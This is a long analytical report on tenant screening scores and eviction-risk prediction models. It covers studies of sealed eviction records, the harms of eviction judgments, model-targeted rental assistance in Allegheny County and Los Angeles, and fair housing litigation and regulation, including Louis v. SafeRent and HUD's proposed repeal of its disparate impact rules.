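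Even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't measure total displacement. Suppose a landlord refuses a tenant with a public record and gives the home to a tenant whose record is sealed. The first tenant doubles up and the second doesn't, so the study would find that public records cause doubling up. But if the city has only one free home, sealing both records would still leave one of them without a home. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect which tenants miss out on a home rather than how many do. The study also doesn't measure whether landlords who couldn't see the sealed filings evicted more of the tenants they accepted.

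### If sealing were permanent

Liao and colleagues point out that landlords had little reason to change their habits in response to a temporary policy. If a state permanently sealed all future filings, landlords might ask for higher rents, larger deposits or stricter proof of income. They might also avoid groups they believe are more likely to have a sealed record.

The study couldn't have detected such changes even if they had begun, because tenants with sealed records and tenants with public ones were looking for homes from the same landlords at roughly the same time. If every landlord had started demanding an extra half month's deposit, both groups would have paid it, and comparing them would not have revealed the increase.

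Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Discrimination seems to have grown after the limits that the Minneapolis Fed describes, but Collinson and colleagues found no sign that landlords changed their screening after New York introduced a right to counsel. SIEPR warns, though, that stronger protection against eviction could lead landlords to screen harder. Neither city sealed its eviction records, so this evidence only hints at what landlords would do if they could not see those records.

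### What an eviction judgment does to a household

If screening prevents some evictions, the benefit depends on how much harm an eviction causes. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the later New York study, measures this harm using court records from Cook County and New York City linked to data on earnings, addresses, shelter use, credit and hospital visits.

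Comparing evicted tenants with other renters overstates the effect of eviction, because evicted tenants were often already in financial trouble. Their earnings fell and their unpaid bills rose before the landlord went to court. In Cook County, evicted tenants earned about $1,600 less per quarter than similar renters who never faced a case, and about $1,000 less than tenants who faced a case but avoided a judgment. Most of that gap had causes other than the eviction.

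To isolate the effect, the researchers used the fact that these courts assign most cases to judges or courtrooms at random. In Cook County, a strict judge (at the 90th percentile) orders an eviction in about 7 more cases out of every 100 than a lenient one (at the 10th). If the strict judge's tenants later do worse, the additional evictions are the likely reason. Suppose 0.24 more of every 100 tenants end up in a shelter under the strict judge. Dividing 0.24 by the 7 additional evictions gives about 0.034, which would mean that an eviction raises a tenant's chance of entering a shelter by 3.4 percentage points.

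| | Effect of an eviction judgment | Compared with tenants who avoided one |
|---|---|---|
| Living at a new address after a year | +8.2 points | 28% more likely |
| Stayed in an emergency shelter in the first year | +3.4 points | nearly five times as likely |
| Earnings per quarter, first year | −$323 | 8% lower |
| Earnings per quarter, second year | −$613 | 14% lower |
| Hospital visits in the first year (New York only) | +0.19 | 29% more |

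An eviction judgment reduced tenants' earnings by about $3,700 over two years. Their credit scores were about 16 points lower in the second year and hadn't recovered by the third and fourth, which could make it harder to pass the next landlord's screening. Evicted tenants didn't move to noticeably poorer neighborhoods. The effects on housing and work were concentrated among women and Black tenants. In the second year, a judgment raised the use of homelessness services by 5.7 percentage points among Black tenants and 6.8 points among women, compared with 3.6 points overall.

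These estimates apply to borderline cases, in which one judge would order an eviction and another wouldn't. Collinson and colleagues also used a different method to estimate the effects on evicted tenants in general, and found them broadly similar but mostly smaller. All the tenants in the study had already faced an eviction filing, so the estimates leave out any harm the filing itself did.

The contrast with the Illinois study is still large. A judgment raised shelter use by 3.4 points, while a public record raised it by between zero and 0.7 points. Losing a home appears to do far more damage than having a public court record, at least for the worst outcomes.

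### How many refusals is an avoided eviction worth?

Screening should not get full credit for every eviction a landlord avoids, because a refused applicant avoids eviction from that home only by never living in it. A tenant who avoids a judgment in court, by contrast, often gets to stay.

TransUnion's 2018 figures imply that a ResidentScore cutoff of 580 leads to 230 refusals for every 59 evictions or skips avoided. In the best case for screening, all 59 would have ended in an eviction judgment, and none of those tenants would face eviction anywhere else. Even on these generous assumptions, landlords would refuse roughly four applicants for each eviction prevented.

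Each avoided judgment then saves a tenant about $3,700 in earnings, or roughly $950 for each person refused, a little more than a month's rent in the Midwestern ledgers. On earnings alone, renters as a group gain only if the average refusal costs an applicant less than $950 in fees, extra searching and worse housing. On shelter use, they gain only if the average refusal raises an applicant's chance of entering a shelter by less than about 0.9 percentage points.

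The Illinois results suggest that shelter use might pass this test, since the estimated effect of a public record was well below 0.9 points. But that estimate includes tenants with records who find a willing landlord straight away, so the effect on those who are refused could be several times larger. And if half the refused tenants who would have defaulted were evicted from their next home instead, both limits would fall by half.

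### What each side can claim

Landlords and screening companies can fairly say that evictions do serious harm and that a landlord who screens well will probably have fewer of them. They can also cite the Illinois study against claims that an eviction record routinely leads to a shelter. Liao and colleagues themselves conclude that the effects are much more modest than tenant advocates and the press usually suggest. But the industry can't claim that fewer evictions at its clients' buildings mean less displacement, because it hasn't shown where the refused applicants went.

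Critics have reasonable but fairly weak evidence that public eviction records cause some tenants to double up, or move into other people's homes. Landlords in Cook County file roughly 33,000 eviction cases a year, according to Collinson and colleagues. Counting one tenant per case, the original estimate would mean about 1,000 more people doubled up a year after their filing. The seasonally adjusted estimate would mean about 430, and possibly none. Most doubling up would happen even if records were sealed, since nearly a fifth of tenants with sealed records were doubled up after a year. Critics can't yet say that scores in particular cause displacement, or that banning them would reduce total displacement.

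Screening on eviction records probably mostly changes who gets displaced, and adds somewhat to the total where homes are scarce. In a city with many vacant homes, refused applicants have a better chance of finding something they can afford, and screening might reduce displacement a little. Where landlords can choose among several applicants for each home, turning away the riskiest ones seems unlikely to leave fewer people without a home.

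## Can the same predictions keep tenants in their homes?

A county with a limited fund for rent debts could use risk predictions to decide which tenants to call first. The most detailed public study of this idea comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes the process the county wanted to improve. A tenant with an eviction notice calls a helpline. Staff check the tenant's income and debt, then add the tenant to a first-come, first-served waiting list. When the tenant reaches the front, a social worker reviews the request and, if the documents are in order, the county pays the rent owed. Many tenants lose their homes while they wait, and others never call. In each group the researchers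 studied, about 75 tenants became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had not applied for help.

The researchers worked with the county's human services department to build a model that lists the 100 people most at risk each month, as many as the department can help. The model covers tenants with an active eviction case from the past four months who aren't already homeless. Since they all face eviction already, it instead predicts whether they will use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months.

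The data link court records from 2012 to 2023 with records of public benefits, public housing, emergency room visits, mental health care and child welfare. From these, the researchers calculated about 7,000 facts per person, such as the number of eviction cases in the past three months or five years. They trained more than 5,000 versions of the model, using only information from before each prediction date, and checked the predictions against what happened in the following year.

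It was difficult to keep information from after the prediction date out of the model. An early version relied heavily on whether the county had a person's actual age or only an estimate. Some programs updated the age whenever someone used them, so the entry could reveal that a person had sought help after the prediction date. A vendor that tests its score on old records could make the same mistake and report higher accuracy than landlords or agencies would see in practice.

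This table shows the average results, leaving out the period of the pandemic eviction ban:

| How the county chooses 100 people | Number who later become homeless | Share of everyone who becomes homeless |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the two best models | 20 | 22% |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15 | 17% |
| Longest wait since a court order allowing eviction | 3 | 3% |
| At random | 2 | 2% |

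The third row is the researchers' approximation of the current waiting list. Both models did far better than the waiting list, but the rule in the second row, which needs only one date per person, achieved most of the same improvement.

The same is true of the study's best-known result. Among people who became homeless without having applied for or received assistance, the random forest model would have identified 28 percent and the simple rule 23 percent. With about 50 such people in each group, that is 14 people compared with 11 or 12. Most of the gain therefore comes from contacting tenants instead of waiting for them to call. Finding two or three more people per list is still worthwhile for a county that already has linked data, but it's a weak reason for another county to spend years building such a system.

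### Who moves up the list

Vajiac and colleagues judged fairness by the share of people heading for homelessness whom the model put on the list. They wanted that share to be higher for Black tenants, who made up 60 percent of those who became homeless in a county that is 14 percent Black. The share for Black tenants was 1.34 times the share for white tenants in one of the two best models and 1.14 times in the other. The models did slightly worse for women. Among people heading for homelessness, women were about 0.9 times as likely as men to be on the list.

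The bigger concern is that the random forest misses nearly everyone who becomes homeless for the first time. They make up about half of those who become homeless after an eviction filing, but the model found only 4 percent of them, compared with 55 percent of those who had been homeless before. Under the current process, more than 80 percent of the people who received assistance in one of the groups studied had never been homeless. Giving the whole fund to people on the model's list would therefore take help away from many people facing homelessness for the first time. The researchers are considering a separate model for this group. Until one works, the county would have good reason to reserve part of the fund for tenants who call.

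The outcome also leaves out people who become homeless without using services. Shelter use is a reasonable measure of street and shelter homelessness in Allegheny County, where a one-day count found 83 percent of homeless people in shelters. But a family that moves in with relatives counts as a success for the program. In the Illinois study of eviction records, tenants were far more likely to move in with other people than to enter a shelter.

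### Has the county used the model?

The researchers first ran the model without letting it affect any decisions. In September 2022 it listed 100 people, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the next year, about as many as the earlier tests predicted. Seventeen of those 22 had neither asked for nor received rental assistance.

Twelve people on the list received assistance through the ordinary process, and four of them, or a third, still used homelessness services, compared with about a fifth of the other 88. The numbers are too small to show that the assistance didn't help, and the 12 may have been worse off to begin with. But the test provides no evidence that paying the debt would have kept the people on the list housed.

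The researchers planned a randomized trial to find out. They would draw up one list using the current process and another using the model, then assign some people on each list to receive assistance. This design raises an ethical problem, because the county would have to withhold money from eligible people who had asked for it. One alternative was to compare people who called when funds were available with people who called after the funds had run out.

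The county has since piloted the model, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*. Officials reported that many people who received assistance were still housed, but they gave no figures or comparison group. No results from the planned trial appear to be public, and it's unclear whether the model now guides the county's regular payments.

### Earlier models for buildings and neighborhoods

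New York City tried to intervene before a landlord went to court. Some owners of rent-stabilized homes, where the law limits rent increases, cut off heat or neglect repairs to drive tenants out so that they can charge more. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Assistance*, Johnson, Ye and colleagues (2019) built models to help a city team decide which of more than 6,000 buildings to visit first. The models' inputs included past visits, landlords' violations, complaints to the city and census data. *Using machine learning to help vulnerable tenants in New York city*, a paper from the same project, estimates that the best model could find 59 percent more buildings with harassment for the same effort. The estimate comes from past records, not a field trial. The project's organizers said the city team would use the results, but there appears to be no public evaluation of whether they helped the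 team find more harassment or keep more tenants housed.

*Forecasting the Number of Tenants At-Risk of Formal Eviction* (Tabar, Jung and colleagues, 2022) used past filings, employment figures and census data to predict monthly eviction filings in the 529 census tracts of Dallas County, Texas, up to three months ahead. Its neural network had a typical error of 4.4 filings per tract, 5 percent less than the best competing model. The network ranked tracts barely better than an ordinary random forest, with rank correlations of 0.685 and 0.679 (1 is a perfect ranking).

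Most of the model's predictive accuracy came from past filings. When the researchers removed them, the correlation became negative, so the model ranked tracts worse than chance. The researchers did not compare the model with a simple list of the tracts that had the most filings last month, which is the comparison a charity deciding where to send its staff would most want to see.

This kind of forecast is becoming easier for small organizations to make. University at Buffalo's *Study* (2026) describes forecasts for the Bronx that use only public zip code data and open-source software. But someone still has to find the tenants at risk within each area.

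### Los Angeles tests prevention before a court case

Programs that start from eviction filings miss people who lose their homes without a filing. ZERO TO THREE's *Guide to Preventing Evictions and Housing Displacement* (2026) notes that young parents often live with family or without a formal lease. A speaker quoted in Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?* (2024) said that many people become homeless after staying on someone's couch or leaving drug treatment or jail.

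Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit therefore acts without waiting for an eviction filing. Its model searches county records of health care, benefits and arrests for people likely to become homeless within 18 months. Staff then call people chosen at random from the high-risk list. Those who enroll get a case manager for four to six months and an average of $6,469 toward rent, food, debts or other needs. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) puts the full cost at a little over $12,000 per household.

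They followed 1,620 people whom the unit tried to reach in 2022 and early 2023. Only 335, or 21 percent, enrolled. The table compares those who enrolled with those who didn't, after adjusting for differences in the records.

| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Used street outreach or temporary housing for homeless people | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% |

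The first row is the source of the program's widely quoted 71 percent reduction. About six enrolled people had this outcome, compared with about 21 if they had had it at the comparison group's rate. The second row shows the outcome that the model predicts and the formal evaluation will use, and the difference there could be due to chance. Blackwell and colleagues state that neither result proves the program worked. Staff couldn't reach some of the people who didn't enroll, and those people may already have been closer to losing their homes in ways the records don't show.

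LAist quotes an even less informative figure, that 90 percent of participants complete the program and are still housed. The model picks people with about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless over 18 months, so most would still be housed after six months without help.

A randomized trial began in February 2023, and the researchers expect results in 2027. It compares people the unit tries to contact with similar people it doesn't. This avoids bias from who chooses to enroll but makes the effect harder to detect. If a third of the first group enrolls, and enrolling lowers homelessness by the pilot's 4.3 percentage points, the two groups will differ by only about 1.4 points. A small difference in 2027 could mean either that the help does little or that too few people received it. Changes to outreach have since raised the enrollment rate by 67 percent, which should make the result easier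 to interpret.

### High risk doesn't always mean high benefit

All these models predict what will happen to someone without extra help. A program also needs an estimate of how much its help would change that. If *r*₀ is a person's risk of homelessness without help and *r*₁ is the risk with it, the models estimate *r*₀, while the benefit of helping is *r*₀ − *r*₁.

The only sure link between the two is that the benefit can't be larger than *r*₀. In Allegheny County, assistance for 100 tenants chosen at random could prevent at most two cases of homelessness, because only two would otherwise occur. Assistance for 100 tenants on the model's list could prevent up to 20. To prevent more than the three cases that would occur on the approximated waiting list, it would have to prevent more than 15 percent of those 20. That seems achievable but isn't certain.

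A group's risk of homelessness can be a poor guide to how much assistance will reduce it. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a trial in Santa Clara County, California, that randomly offered temporary financial assistance to people thought to be at imminent risk. The assistance averaged nearly $2,000 and lowered homelessness by 3.8 percentage points, from a base of only 4.1 percent. The Los Angeles pilot served people with a risk of about 31 percent, and the difference in homelessness was 4.3 points.

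| | Risk without help | Reduction | People helped per case prevented | Cost per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | 4.1% | 3.8 points | 26 | about $50,000 |
| Los Angeles, if the pilot's difference is real | 30.9% | 4.3 points | 23 | about $280,000 |

The two programs measured homelessness differently, and the Santa Clara cost covers only the money paid out. The true effect in Los Angeles could be zero or much larger. Still, people with more than seven times the risk don't seem to have gained much more.

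Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, offers a possible explanation. Dalton told Data-Smart City Solutions that money often keeps families with children housed, but that people at very high risk, many of them in a mental health crisis, need other support. The Santa Clara results partly conflict with this, because money helped more there when people had been homeless before and had no children. Perhaps money helps more as risk rises, until lack of money is no longer the main problem, but nobody has shown this.

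Research on other services is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a program for unemployed workers in which better predictions of how long people would claim benefits were generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. By contrast, Allegheny County estimates that giving subsidized housing to people likely to stay longest in shelters would prevent 2.4 times as many shelter days per home as giving it to the average shelter resident. Risk is a good guide there because housing someone who would leave the shelter next week anyway prevents only a few shelter days.

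The type of help matters too. *Personalizing homelessness prevention* reports a randomized trial in King County, Washington, in which young adults and families assigned to case management and financial assistance were no less likely to be evicted. Its non-randomized results suggest that case management works better when it is intensive and the money arrives quickly. Even an accurate list of at-risk tenants would do little to keep them in their homes if the program paid only after they had left.

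An agency might still choose to help the people at greatest risk because they have the most to lose, even if spending the money on others would prevent more homelessness. That choice is defensible, but the agency can't base it on a prediction alone.

### Can a short questionnaire do the job?

Programs in the San Francisco Bay Area use an online questionnaire to score applicants' risk. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) examined about 55,000 applications from May 2021 to July 2025. The programs gave priority to people who scored above a threshold or had been homeless in the past two years. Because 61 percent of applicants met this standard, the programs often had to choose among them. The questionnaire also misses anyone who doesn't apply.

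In Allegheny County, a sensible first step would be to call recently sued tenants who have been homeless before. A more complex model would then need evidence that it prevents more homelessness than this rule does. In St. Louis, too, canvassing whole neighborhoods found nearly as many filings as the best model did.

### Landlords who score sitting tenants

Some British social landlords, which rent homes mostly to people on low incomes, use predictions to decide which tenants to call about late rent. According to Camden Council's *RentSense*, the London borough arranged a six-month pilot of Mobysoft's software of the same name. The software analyzes payments on each rent account and lists the tenants in arrears whom staff should contact first. A tenant who always pays a week late may not need a call, but a small debt from a tenant who used to pay reliably may be an early sign of trouble.

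Mobysoft's claims are much stronger than the public evidence for them. *RentSense*, a listing for public-sector buyers, lists the software's precision as 95 percent and the share of relevant cases it finds as 99 percent. These figures appear under caseload reduction, so they probably concern which accounts need attention, not which tenants will lose their homes. Predicting that a tenant in debt will still owe money next week is much easier than predicting an eviction next year. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that calling tenants helped them.

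Housing Technology's *Mobysoft's independent validation of arrears performance* reports independent verification that landlords using RentSense outperformed others by 23 percent over five years. That is better than an unchecked claim, but landlords that buy such software may also have better staff or tenants with steadier incomes. One customer, Queens Cross Housing, cut arrears by more than £100,000 and evicted nobody in 2019/20, but it had also replaced standard letters with personal contact, which could explain much of the improvement. A landlord could test RentSense by giving the software's list to a random half of its rent officers and comparing their tenants' debts and evictions with the other half's, but no such trial appears to be public.

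### The same warning could prompt a nonrenewal

The choice between a payment plan and a nonrenewal can be close. The earlier calculation of when it pays to refuse an applicant assumed that a good tenancy earns two months' rent and a bad one loses five. Under those assumptions, replacing a tenant with an average applicant after a two-week vacancy is worth 0.87 of a month's rent.

| What the landlord does about a tenant with a 25 percent risk of default | Expected value, in months' rent |
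|---|---|
| Renews the lease and does nothing else | 0.25 |
| Replaces the tenant after two weeks | 0.87 |
| Renews with a payment plan that halves the risk | 1.13 |

These values come from new leases, so they are only a rough guide for sitting tenants. But they suggest that a landlord with other applicants waiting has a financial reason to keep the tenant only if help lowers the risk from 25 percent to below about 16 percent. A landlord who doubts that help works could use the same warning to profit by replacing the tenant. Suing earlier would also affect more tenants who were about to recover, like the 15 percent of sued tenants in the Midwestern ledgers who would mostly have resumed paying.

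Social landlords exist to house poorer tenants, so they have less reason to replace them. But they still need the rent, and Mobysoft's *RentSense Service Description 2024/25* (2026) lists maximizing rental income alongside treating arrears cases fairly. A landlord that says it scores tenants to help them could record what staff did after each warning. An auditor could then check whether flagged tenants faced more eviction filings or nonrenewals than others with similar debts.

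The score is safer with someone who can't evict the tenant. In Los Angeles and Allegheny County, public agencies hold the lists. Landlords may still learn something, because an agency has to talk to them to pay the rent debt or mediate a dispute. If a program is limited to tenants already in court, some landlords may also sue sooner once they learn that the county pays the debts of people they have sued.

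### What a false positive costs when the flag brings help

Of the 100 people on Allegheny County's monthly list, about 80 won't use homelessness services within the year. If a landlord turned away all 100 because they were on the list, about 80 would lose a home because of a prediction that didn't come true. When the county offers to pay their rent instead, those 80 get help with a debt that most of them probably owe, since they are already facing eviction. They can also decline the help, as 163 people did in the Los Angeles pilot.

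A payment to someone wrongly flagged still uses money that might have kept someone else housed. The people missing from the list therefore matter more than the false positives on it. The model misses nearly four in five of the people who become homeless, including almost all of those who become homeless for the first time.

Being flagged can hurt tenants in other ways. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) warns that labeling someone as high risk may cause distress, mistrust or stigma. A caller who opens with "our records suggest you may become homeless" also reveals how much the agency knows. Opening with an offer of help with the rent would be kinder and probably more effective.

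A false positive does little harm only as long as the list stays with the agency. If a screening company obtained it, the 80 people would look like bad risks to every landlord who bought a report, and a record of a mental health crisis could count against them without the landlord seeing it.

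## What does the law require, and which reforms are proposed?

In the United States, two federal laws apply when a landlord receives a screening company's prediction. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 restricts the grounds for denying housing, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates screening reports. Neither law requires a company to prove that its score predicts anything before selling it.

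### The three-step test for disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act bars discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. A landlord who turns away Black applicants on purpose plainly breaks it. Scores raise the harder problem of disparate impact. HUD's regulations contain a three-step test for it, which the Second Circuit, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), describes as follows. (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.)

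1. The person suing shows that a specific practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as collecting the rent.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

Suppose a landlord's cutoff refuses 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of 1,000 white applicants. The applicants meet the first step if they can show that the cutoff caused this gap. The landlord then produces data showing that low scorers default three times as often as other tenants. The applicants then propose a version of the score that ignores dismissed court cases, refuses 220 Black and 145 white applicants, and avoids nearly as many defaults. The landlord would probably lose, although the regulation doesn't say how much accuracy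 a landlord has to give up.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, concerned how a Texas agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court also limited the doctrine by calling for "robust" proof of causation, so that defendants aren't liable for racial disparities they did not create. It said the law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers to housing.

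Appeals courts disagree about how much this language adds to the first step. The disagreement matters a great deal for scores because a screening company can truthfully say that it didn't create the racial gap in credit histories.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers tenant screening reports as well as credit reports. Companies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A company doesn't necessarily break the law by making a single mistake, but it can by using careless procedures, such as searching on a name alone or never checking how a case ended. Regulators' $15 million case against TransUnion's screening subsidiary was about such failures. In January 2024, the CFPB advised companies to keep out duplicate entries and sealed cases and to include outcomes. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, along with dozens of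 other guidance documents, but the statutory duty remains.

That duty covers facts about the applicant. If every record is correct but the score still rates someone who would have paid as high risk, that person has no obvious remedy under the act.

Companies can generally report an eviction case for seven years and a bankruptcy for ten. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting criminal convictions. The seven-year limit on eviction cases applies no matter who won, so a tenant who beat an eviction suit in 2020 may still find it on a report in 2026.

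Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report, or asks for a larger deposit, must notify the applicant. The notice must name the screening company and explain the rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. It must also state that the company didn't make the decision, which encourages screening companies to say that the landlord is responsible. If the landlord used a credit score, the notice must give the score and the main factors behind it. But the act defines a credit score as something lenders use, so it's doubtful whether a rental risk score counts.

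When an applicant disputes a record, the company has to investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. By then the landlord has often rented the home to someone else. Applicants can also ask for their whole file, but the act lets companies leave risk scores out of it, so a renter can correct the records behind a score without learning the score.

### Louis v. SafeRent

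Mary Louis's lawsuit tested whether the Fair Housing Act applies to a company that sells tenant scores. Judge Angel Kelley's (2023) *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* sets out the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them. Louis had a voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent when she applied to an apartment complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. Metropolitan wrote that her SafeRent Score was below its minimum. When she offered references from her landlord and employer, it replied that it didn't accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She eventually found an apartment that cost $200 more a month.

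Monica Douglas, the second plaintiff, had a voucher that paid 57 percent of her rent. Another landlord refused her after SafeRent's screening, citing her credit and a housing court record, but accepted her after a local advocacy group helped her appeal. The third plaintiff was the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a charity that spent extra time finding homes for clients the screening had excluded.

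They sued in May 2022. They argued mainly that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the income a landlord would receive from the voucher. Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average, so the formula would predictably lead landlords to refuse more of them. The plaintiffs claimed racial discrimination under federal and Massachusetts law. They also sued under the state's ban on discriminating by source of income, which covers vouchers, and claimed that selling the score was an unfair business practice.

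SafeRent Solutions (2022) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only provides a service and that landlords make the housing decisions. CDIA's *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2023) added that screening and credit data help landlords manage risk and comply with the law. The Justice Department (2023) sided with the plaintiffs, telling the court that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies.

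Kelley let the discrimination claims go ahead in July 2023. The act forbids making housing unavailable because of race, and its wording doesn't limit that ban to whoever makes the final decision. Kelley also found it plausible that SafeRent in effect made the decision. A landlord picked the minimum score but couldn't see or change the formula, and Metropolitan had told Louis that it couldn't override the result.

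The defendants also objected that the plaintiffs had no figures on who got apartments. The plaintiffs had only general credit data, such as median scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley accepted the inference that lower credit scores led to more refusals and declined to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing weights that SafeRent kept secret. The defendants argued that SafeRent hadn't caused the inequality behind those figures, but Kelley answered that the company had chosen to rely on it.

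That answer is persuasive, but it may not satisfy courts that read *Inclusive Communities* more strictly. The plaintiffs would also have needed stronger evidence before a trial, because credit was only one part of the score and a gap among all consumers may differ from the gap among a particular landlord's applicants. At this early stage, a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so Kelley decided only that the case could continue.

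Kelley dismissed the claim of unfair business practices because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged anything egregious enough. A formula can therefore discriminate unlawfully without violating consumer protection law.

### The settlement and its limits

The two sides went to a mediator before exchanging much evidence, and Judge Kelley gave the settlement final approval on November 20, 2024. Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, puts the total at $2.275 million in its case summary, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), $1.175 million of that was for a fund to compensate voucher holders and cover administrative costs, and up to $1.1 million was for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

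SafeRent had records of more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications that scored below the landlord's acceptance threshold between May 2020 and September 2023. The company didn't record race or voucher status, but it estimated that 3,300 to 4,200 people qualified for compensation. After the expected costs and payments of up to $10,000 each to Louis and Douglas, the fund would have paid an average of roughly $240 to $320 if everyone who qualified had claimed. That is little more than one month of Louis's extra rent. Shares would be larger if fewer people claimed, but the money was probably less important than the changes SafeRent agreed to make.

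For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a SafeRent Score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers unless an outside body has validated the score for voucher holders. It removed the score from reports under its "affordable" model. Landlords who buy the "market" or "no-credit" model must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they receive a score. Cohen Milstein describes these terms as protection for voucher holders in Massachusetts and a baseline that screening companies nationwide should follow.

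SafeRent still gives landlords the underlying records, so a landlord can read about an old credit card debt and refuse a voucher holder because of it. The settlement prevents SafeRent from turning that debt into a score or a recommendation. The experiment with simulated reports suggests this could help, since landlords were harsher when they saw a high-risk rating than when they saw only the details.

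The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement also decided no legal question, and no court has ruled on whether the SafeRent Score actually had a disparate impact, whether landlords needed it, or whether a fairer alternative would have worked. Other judges may find Kelley's earlier ruling persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

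### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

SafeRent won the other leading case under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. That case concerned criminal records, not a score. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software reported that it had found a record, and the property manager, WinnResidential, refused him. Arroyo learned months later that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was then withdrawn. Mikhail moved in 14 months after the application.

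In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, Judge Vanessa Bryant (2023) ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims after a ten-day trial, six days before Kelley's ruling in the Louis case. She awarded Mikhail $4,000 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. CoreLogic had refused to release his file without a power of attorney, which his injury left him unable to grant.

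On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the result on housing but corrected the reasoning. It agreed with Kelley that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies, but held that a company is liable only if its conduct directly caused the refusal, not merely if the refusal was foreseeable. WinnResidential chose which offenses CrimSAFE would look for, how far back it would search and which staff saw the details, and then made the decision. The court also reversed the $4,000 award because Arroyo never supplied a valid copy of the document appointing her Mikhail's conservator, or legal guardian.

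The decision does not settle whether score vendors can be liable. *A Home for Digital Equity* points out that an algorithm was part of the landlord's decision in both cases. But CrimSAFE filtered records by the landlord's own criteria, whereas SafeRent wrote the formula that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A vendor could still argue that the landlord chooses the threshold and makes a separate decision after seeing the score. The outcome may depend on how landlords use the product. The Second Circuit accepted that a company might be liable if the landlord were a "mere conduit" for its policy, and Metropolitan described itself to Louis in similar terms.

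The Second Circuit also ruled that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had sued alongside Arroyo, had no right to sue because spending money to investigate and oppose CrimSAFE didn't count as an injury. A charity that places clients in homes, like the one in Somerville, may still be able to sue. But the ruling is a real obstacle to challenging screening companies, because few renters know which company screened them.

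### HUD's retreat from disparate impact

In spring 2024, HUD published guidance on applying the Fair Housing Act to rental screening, including screening by algorithm. The agency warned that landlords and screening companies could both be liable, and advised them to use only relevant records, explain refusals and let applicants contest them.

HUD has since changed its position. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the department now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked guidance it considers inconsistent with the text of the act. It's unclear whether that includes the 2024 screening guidance. The guidance never bound the courts, and landlords can no longer safely treat it as HUD's view.

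On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact regulations, including the three-step test. The proposal follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. HUD argues that courts should interpret the act themselves, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law. The first Trump administration rewrote the test in 2020, but a court blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. Williams (2026) explains in *HUD Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Regulations in New Proposal* that HUD offers no replacement this time.

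Comments closed on February 13, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. HUD says removing the regulations would not change anyone's rights. In *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, Harrold writes for the National Apartment Association that the removal would substantially change the agency's interpretation. Both are partly right. The statute and the 2015 Supreme Court ruling would remain, so renters could still sue. But courts would have to take the test for disparate impact from earlier decisions, which vary, and renters could expect less help from HUD.

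### What states are doing

State officials could fill some of the gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, affirming that federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending remain enforceable. The guidance creates no new rights, but it gives landlords and vendors in those states reason to expect enforcement whatever HUD does. State law can also go further than federal law, as Massachusetts law does by protecting voucher holders.

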